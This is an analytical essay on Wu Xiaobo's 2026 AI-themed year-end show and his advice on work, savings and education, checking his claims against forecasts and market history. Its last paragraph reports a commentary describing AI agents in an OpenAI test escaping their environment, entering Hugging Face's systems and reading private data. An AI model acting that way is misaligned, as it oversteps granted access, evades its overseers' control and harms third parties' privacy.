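Wu put AI in the title of his year-end show in 2025. Luo had already included an AI revolution among the five "black swans" of his speech at the end of 2016, as RADII noted, but Wu emphasised factories more. The organisers say that he prepared by visiting 66 companies and more than 30 smart factories, and 千龙网 reports that he also visited Huaqiangbei, the electronics market district in Shenzhen.

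Wu likes to present himself as a reporter. He titled a 2024 lecture at Fudan University "I have always been a reporter", according to the university's newspaper. The promotional text on 千龙网 similarly contrasts his visits with the grand theories of people who stay in their studies.

The count may be unreliable because it comes from publicity for the next show. 中华网 and 千龙网 both posted their notices at 14:16 on 29 October 2026, which suggests a single campaign rather than independent reporting. 千龙网 took its text from a news site in the city of Rizhao and advised readers to check the facts with the parties concerned. Neither notice names the companies, explains whether they own the factories, or describes what Wu concluded from the visits.

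Even an accurate count would leave the same selection problem as in *The Great Failure*, because Wu went to smart factories, where the technology was already in place. A visitor there can learn a lot about what AI does when a company has made it work, but much less about how many companies bought the same tools and gave up. Managers also have good reason to show a famous writer their best production line.

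The 2026 edition seems to start from that second group. It is due on 26 December in Xiamen, Fujian province, at a conference centre with room for about 5,000 people. According to 中华网, one of its subjects is companies that have paid for AI tools but learn nothing as a whole because their staff only try them out here and there.

The organisers are marketing the evening to two audiences. The notice on 中华网 is aimed at founders, chief executives and heads of digital projects who are planning their 2027 budgets. The one on 千龙网 describes the talk as easy for ordinary people to follow and helpful to their careers. Bajiuling has also been building interest with free talks on the channel. Wu discussed AI's effects on organisations and individuals with the computer scientist and investor Kai-Fu Lee on 15 November, and the Wu Xiaobo Channel announced a talk on education for 23 November with three guests,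 two of whom had founded education companies. That announcement ended with an invitation to Xiamen.

The material from Yiwu and Paris is meant to show that a stall run by a married couple and a multinational manufacturer both have to work out how to fit general-purpose AI into their own business, but they share this question only in a very general sense. As 千龙网 describes them, the stallholders want to know whether a tool will soon save them translation fees and bring in more enquiries from abroad. They can try one for a week and drop it. A car maker has to fit years of research to European rules, local habits and after-sales service, and it may not find out for years whether it chose well.

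The plan for managers is more concrete. 中华网 lists four things that Wu means to ask of a company that uses AI:

- It should decide which employee gives the AI its instructions, and to what standard.
- It should set limits on the internal documents and data that the AI can use.
- It should have people check the AI's work at important points, and make particular jobs responsible for its accuracy.
- When something goes wrong, it should trace the cause, correct the process and keep a record of what worked.

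AI may also prepare the figures and suggest options for a business decision, but the manager has to check the reasoning, know the market and take responsibility for the choice. Wu also plans to sort AI spending by whether it is meant to make existing work more efficient, improve customers' experience or build a new business. He would judge the first kind by cost, efficiency and delivery time.

Most of this is sensible, ordinary quality control, but checking takes time. If an employee needs an hour to check a report that AI wrote in a minute, the company has saved much less than it seems, and a manager under pressure will be tempted to sign off without checking. Wu's own measures of cost and delivery time would reflect this if the company counts the hours its staff spend checking.

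The list also suits a chatbot better than an AI agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. The notice promises to explain how staff and agents can work together, but in all four points a person makes a request, the AI produces something, and a person checks it. An agent may already have written to a customer or paid a supplier before anyone checks. A company that uses agents therefore has to decide what they may do without asking and who can stop them. The published plan limits the data that AI can use, but not the actions it can take.

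## What Wu argues about AI, work, savings and education

Wu bases his advice to individuals about AI on the idea of "AI content" (含AI量), meaning how far a person's work, savings or education draws on AI. The phrase plays on 含金量 ("gold content"), which Chinese speakers use for the real worth of a diploma or job title. The fullest account is the article of 5 December 2026 that the Wu Xiaobo Channel drew from three episodes of Wu's audio programme, 每天听见吴晓波 ("Hear Wu Xiaobo Every Day").

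An editor who signs as Xiaoba (小巴), not Wu, wrote the article, and mixes Wu's words with further explanation without always marking which is which. Wu is clearly the source of the phrase and of the accompanying image of two snowballs that a person rolls through life, one for career and one for wealth. The third heading, on the child's AI content, may be the editor's extension.

"AI content" has no fixed unit of measurement. Savers can work out what share of their money is in AI companies, but nobody can do the same for a career, and the editor warns that AI content at work means more than knowing a few tools. In June the channel had used the phrase much more literally. Its guide for parents, *600多所高校抢占AI，“新天坑”专业出现了* (2026), described 38 new university degrees as rich in AI content and counted "intelligent" seven times and "digital" four times in their names.

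### Work

Wu expects the next five to eight years to bring a rare upheaval in working life. The editor compares it with the arrival of the internet in the late 1990s, which anyone could use and which affected only information, whereas AI takes over people's abilities and is moving into factories. On this account, writers survived the internet because it changed only how their work reached readers, but now AI can write. The claim that writers survived is true of Wu, who went from a news agency to WeChat and grew richer, but less true of newspaper staff whose employers lost their advertising.

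His example of high AI content is an employee who used Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, so thoroughly that he became a "super individual" (超级个体). One person can now direct several AI agents at once, which Wu says is new in 250 years of economics.

Wu uses company earnings to illustrate what AI will leave for people to do. He says about 200 people in China used to analyse quarterly reports, writing 100 pieces and competing to write the best. In future, he says, there may be 10,000 pieces, 9,999 of them by AI. Only one or two points in them will be worth anything, and the best will still come from a human. The editor concludes that AI replaces the average, while people are outliers because of their talent, feeling for life and insight into what others really need.

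Wu's numbers are rough, since China has several thousand registered securities analysts. He also seems to miss how bleak they are. If people write only one of the 10,000 pieces, nearly all of the 200 analysts will need other work. Wu's point that outliers are safe is little comfort to most people, who are not outliers.

AI's research results in autumn 2026 also count against the claim that the best idea will be human. In October OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. It withdrew three of the manuscripts over an error. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem open for decades. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely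 generated by AI", according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

This is above-average work, and OpenAI's manuscripts show how a model that usually fails can still produce it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had about 4,000 problems to try. It therefore made progress on fewer than one in ten. The low success rate hardly matters in mathematics, because people or proof-checking software can test each proof and discard the failures.

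An investor with 10,000 earnings analyses has no such test. The investor may need years to learn which analyst saw trouble coming, and by then the insight is worthless. AI has also done worse at some open-ended research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The better model achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain.

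The autumn's results show that Wu's claim is false as a general rule about people and AI. It may still hold for judgments about companies, customers and taste, where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a plausible one. But Wu gives no evidence that it does, and his example assumes that the best analysis is human.

### A privilege of the few?

Cui Cui (崔璀), a guest on the audio programme, asked Wu whether work would become a privilege of the few. He said it would not within five to eight years. He discussed this further in *吴晓波对话吴声* (2026), a conversation with Wu Sheng (吴声), who also gives an annual business speech. The channel published the conversation on 11 November.

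Wu proposed an 80/20 rule under which workers hand the junior 80 percent of their work to AI and concentrate on the rest, and a company turns 20 percent of its people into super individuals. He acknowledged that not everyone would get the chance. He also said that three people can now do the work that used to take ten, with AI or partner companies replacing the other seven.

At that rate a company has to produce more than three times as much to keep all ten. Wu also expects each company to build an "AI brain" that stores years of experience, and Wu Sheng pointed out that the experience would remain even when employees left. Wu agreed that this was why companies would keep their value, however strong individuals became. An owner might buy AI for that reason, but an employee who has followed Wu's advice and become exceptional has more cause to worry, because the company may be able to dismiss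 them and still keep their skill.

Wu's optimism therefore depends on new kinds of work. At his 2020 year-end show he predicted that every company would have a livestreaming room, and he now says 100 million people work in related trades. He thinks the next source of work could be the AI comic drama (AI漫剧), a short animated serial made with AI. He says China has about a million of them this year and might one day have five million, with two or three million people working on them.

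Wu doubts that people read much more after news portals replaced 16 newspaper pages with tens of thousands of web pages. Viewers' time is also limited, so five times as many dramas will not bring in five times the money. Wu Sheng mentioned a company with about 10,000 employees who use AI to make short dramas for foreign audiences. Their basic pay is 3,000 to 4,000 yuan a month, though he said they liked the work and could earn much more from a hit.

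### The jobs forecast

To support Wu's answer to Cui, the editor cites an unnamed institution's forecast that AI will destroy jobs by 2030 but also create more than 100 million. Wu had named the institution in his conversation with Wu Sheng, saying the World Bank had forecast in a report that AI would eliminate 87 million jobs and create 130 million, a net gain of 43 million.

He probably had the wrong institution. The best-known forecast of this kind comes from the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual meeting in Davos. Its *Future of Jobs Report 2025* forecasts 170 million new jobs and 92 million lost by 2030, a net gain of 78 million. Wu's figures don't match these either. They are closer to a mix of numbers from two older editions, one forecasting 133 million new jobs by 2022 and the other 85 million lost by 2025.

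The forum surveyed more than 1,000 large employers, with over 14 million workers, about how they expected their workforce to change. It then scaled up the answers using international employment statistics. Employers know their own plans, but they answered before AI agents could do work that takes a programmer a day. Their answers also don't cover companies that don't exist yet.

The larger problem is that the 78 million covers every cause of change, including ageing populations and the move to clean energy. For AI and information processing alone, the forum expected 11 million new jobs and 9 million lost ones. The net gain of two million is less than 0.1% of the world's more than three billion workers. If Wu had this forecast in mind, it supports him much less than he thinks.

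Wu is more convincing when he says that we know who will lose their jobs but not who will get the new ones. He tells people whose work AI might replace to start looking for the new jobs now, which is sensible however many jobs there turn out to be.

### Savings

The channel's editor introduces the second snowball by asking whether a New Yorker of 55 or one of 25 will have the steadier income over the next ten years. The editor suggests it may be the older one, who has 55 percent of their assets in shares and funds. Their value fluctuates, but the editor considers it certain to grow over ten years. The younger one has a few tens of thousands of dollars and has to rely on AI content at work.

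The editor therefore advises middle-class families to rearrange their assets to include AI. They can choose a broad AI fund or single companies, add shares that pay good dividends, and divide the money between China and other countries as they like. The editor warns against betting everything on AI. AI is there for growth, while dividends and cash flow provide stability, because a middle-class family needs to avoid financial collapse more than it needs to get rich. The editor attributes only the snowball to Wu by name, so the other details may not be his.

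Holding bank or power company shares as ballast is sound in principle. If AI shares fall, these companies may go on paying dividends, and the family is less likely to have to sell at the bottom. A better argument for owning AI shares than the article's is that they partly insure a worker's wages, because the owners of AI companies may gain some of what workers lose if AI takes over their work. But the 25-year-old who most needs this insurance can't afford many shares.

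The promise of growth over ten years is wrong. American shares lost money between the end of 1999 and the end of 2009, even counting dividends. The Shanghai index stood above 6,000 at its peak in October 2007 and at about 3,400 ten years later. The 55-year-old in the riddle will be 65 when the ten years end and may not be able to wait for a recovery.

Shortly before the article appeared, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to financial risks. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank said AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and that this made trouble more likely to spread. It also said share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures and depended on AI delivering the expected profits.

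The editor treats the past year's surges in computing shares as the market repricing AI content. That may explain why the shares rose, but it is not a reason to buy them afterwards. The Bank's concern about borrowing also applies to the dividend-paying shares held as ballast, because many of the large dividends come from banks and insurers, which can lose money on loans and bonds. A family that owns both AI shares and bank shares may be less protected than it thinks, though Chinese banks are less exposed to this danger than American or British ones.

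Wu asked several experts which year in the internet's history 2026 resembles, and most said 1995. He told Wu Sheng that this was good news because the wave had only just begun, and that Meta, Google and Amazon did not exist in 1995. He was wrong about Amazon, which opened its online bookshop that year.

Investors who bought the Nasdaq index in 1995 were still ahead after the crash that began in 2000, but those who bought at the peak in March 2000 had to wait 15 years for it to return to that level. Wu's experts may be right about the technology, but share prices may already be closer to those of 1999. If 2026 does resemble 1995, some of the companies that will matter most don't exist yet, so savers cannot yet buy their shares.

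The editor doesn't suggest how much to invest in AI, discuss whether AI investments are expensive, or disclose what Wu and his funds own. The article doesn't name any investment products, and it ends with an invitation to listen to the three episodes. But Bajiuling was selling finance courses by 2019, so it has a commercial interest in readers who worry about their savings.

### Education

Wu says parents may be spending more than any generation in history and raising the most lost generation. The article's editor supports this with a 2023 survey of about 10,000 people at 478 universities, in which 73.39 percent said they did not know where their lives were heading. The article gives no earlier figure, so the survey can't show that students used to be less lost.

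Middle-class parents have put most of this money into flats near good schools, tutoring and study abroad. The editor doubts that it still buys what it used to, because employers have begun training people themselves. The American software company Palantir recruits school leavers, the appliance maker Gree runs a technical school, and the robot maker Unitree has set up robotics colleges with vocational schools. Three companies are too few to show that degrees are losing their value, but they give families another option.

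The first piece of advice is not to assume that a field booming today will provide a child with a living for life. The channel's figures on AI degrees are the best argument for this. Its June guide reported that Chinese universities had added more than 400 AI programmes between 2020 and 2024, and that more than 600 universities now offered the subject. In 2025 applicants searched for it 2.3 times as often as for computer science. A student who starts this year will graduate in 2030 alongside students from all those programmes, whatever employers want by then.

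This is hard to reconcile with the advice on savings. The editor wants families to invest in AI because the market has revalued it, but warns them against choosing a degree because the subject is in fashion. The best defence is that a student can't recover the four years spent on a degree, whereas a saver can sell a fund in a day.

The second piece of advice is to avoid handing one's thinking to a tool. People talk about "AI brain atrophy" (AI脑萎缩), and one teacher complained that student essays were ornate, tidy and soulless. The editor replies that people become stupid by outsourcing their thinking, not by using tools. Wu adds the economist John Maynard Keynes's remark that the difficulty lies less in new ideas than in escaping old ones. Parents should accept that the path they took may not suit their children.

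The distinction between using a tool and outsourcing one's thinking is useful but hard to apply. A manager who asks AI for a report wants the report, while a teacher who sets an essay mostly wants the student to do the work of writing it. Beginners at work also learn by doing, yet Wu's 80/20 rule would give AI the junior tasks they learn from, such as writing ordinary earnings analyses. Without that practice, they are unlikely to be able to write exceptional ones.

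### Kai-Fu Lee's answer

Kai-Fu Lee gave more specific advice on degrees when he talked with Wu on 15 November 2026. According to the channel's account, Lee said AI will most easily crush people in fields where answers can be verified quickly, such as programming and mathematics. He said biology, chemistry and materials science leave people more room because results take longer. He thinks students should first learn how to learn and then choose a subject they love.

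Lee's rule explains the autumn's results better than Wu's contrast between the average and the exceptional. AI did so well in mathematics because it could try many ideas and quickly find out which ones worked. Choosing a degree because AI is slow at the subject is still risky, since automated laboratories could shorten the wait for results in chemistry before a student graduates. Lee's advice that students choose something they love reduces that risk.

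In August, Lee had sounded more like Wu. Teng Han (滕晗, 2026), in *李开复：AI时代 人的优势在“右脑”*, reported a talk at Peking University in which Lee said that AI is strong in the "left brain" but lacks a "right brain", which he linked to empathy, taste and vision. He argued that AI could not have come up with the iPhone or the reusable rocket, because no data suggested they were worth trying. He told people to work in fields without data.

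Lee also has a commercial interest. His company, 01.AI, has moved its headquarters to Hangzhou, where Bajiuling is based, and now concentrates on bringing AI into traditional companies, according to Xinhua's 24 November interview with him. Wu wants the owners of such companies at his show.

### Safety and regulation

Wu seems to have said little or nothing in public about whether people can keep control of advanced AI or how governments should regulate it. Searches of Chinese news and the wider web for his name with the words for loss of control, safety, regulation, ethics and pause found no statement by him. This is weak evidence, because he publishes so much that the searches could easily have missed a comment. His Caixin blog alone lists 77 articles for 2026, and he also has an audio programme.

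The remark in the December article that technology has not come to destroy us is also about work. It follows Wu's answer about whether work will become a privilege, and the next sentence is about which jobs will disappear. It would be wrong to quote it as his opinion on whether AI could threaten human survival, and the words may be the editor's.

His closest comments are about management. The October notice for his show mentions human checks on AI's work and limits on the data it can use. In November he told Wu Sheng that a company's human decision-maker and its AI brain would first have to be fitted together and would then enter a kind of contest. He worried about whether the boss would be good enough for the AI. He didn't discuss what to do if the AI acted against the boss's wishes.

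Business readers in China could find discussion of AI loss of control elsewhere. Zheng Youde (郑友德, 2026) called it a hot public topic in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*, a commentary of 20 September for the financial news outlet Yicai. Zheng described how AI agents in an OpenAI security test had escaped their test environment, entered the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and read private data. Zheng thought such cases called for tighter controls but did not justify halting all research.
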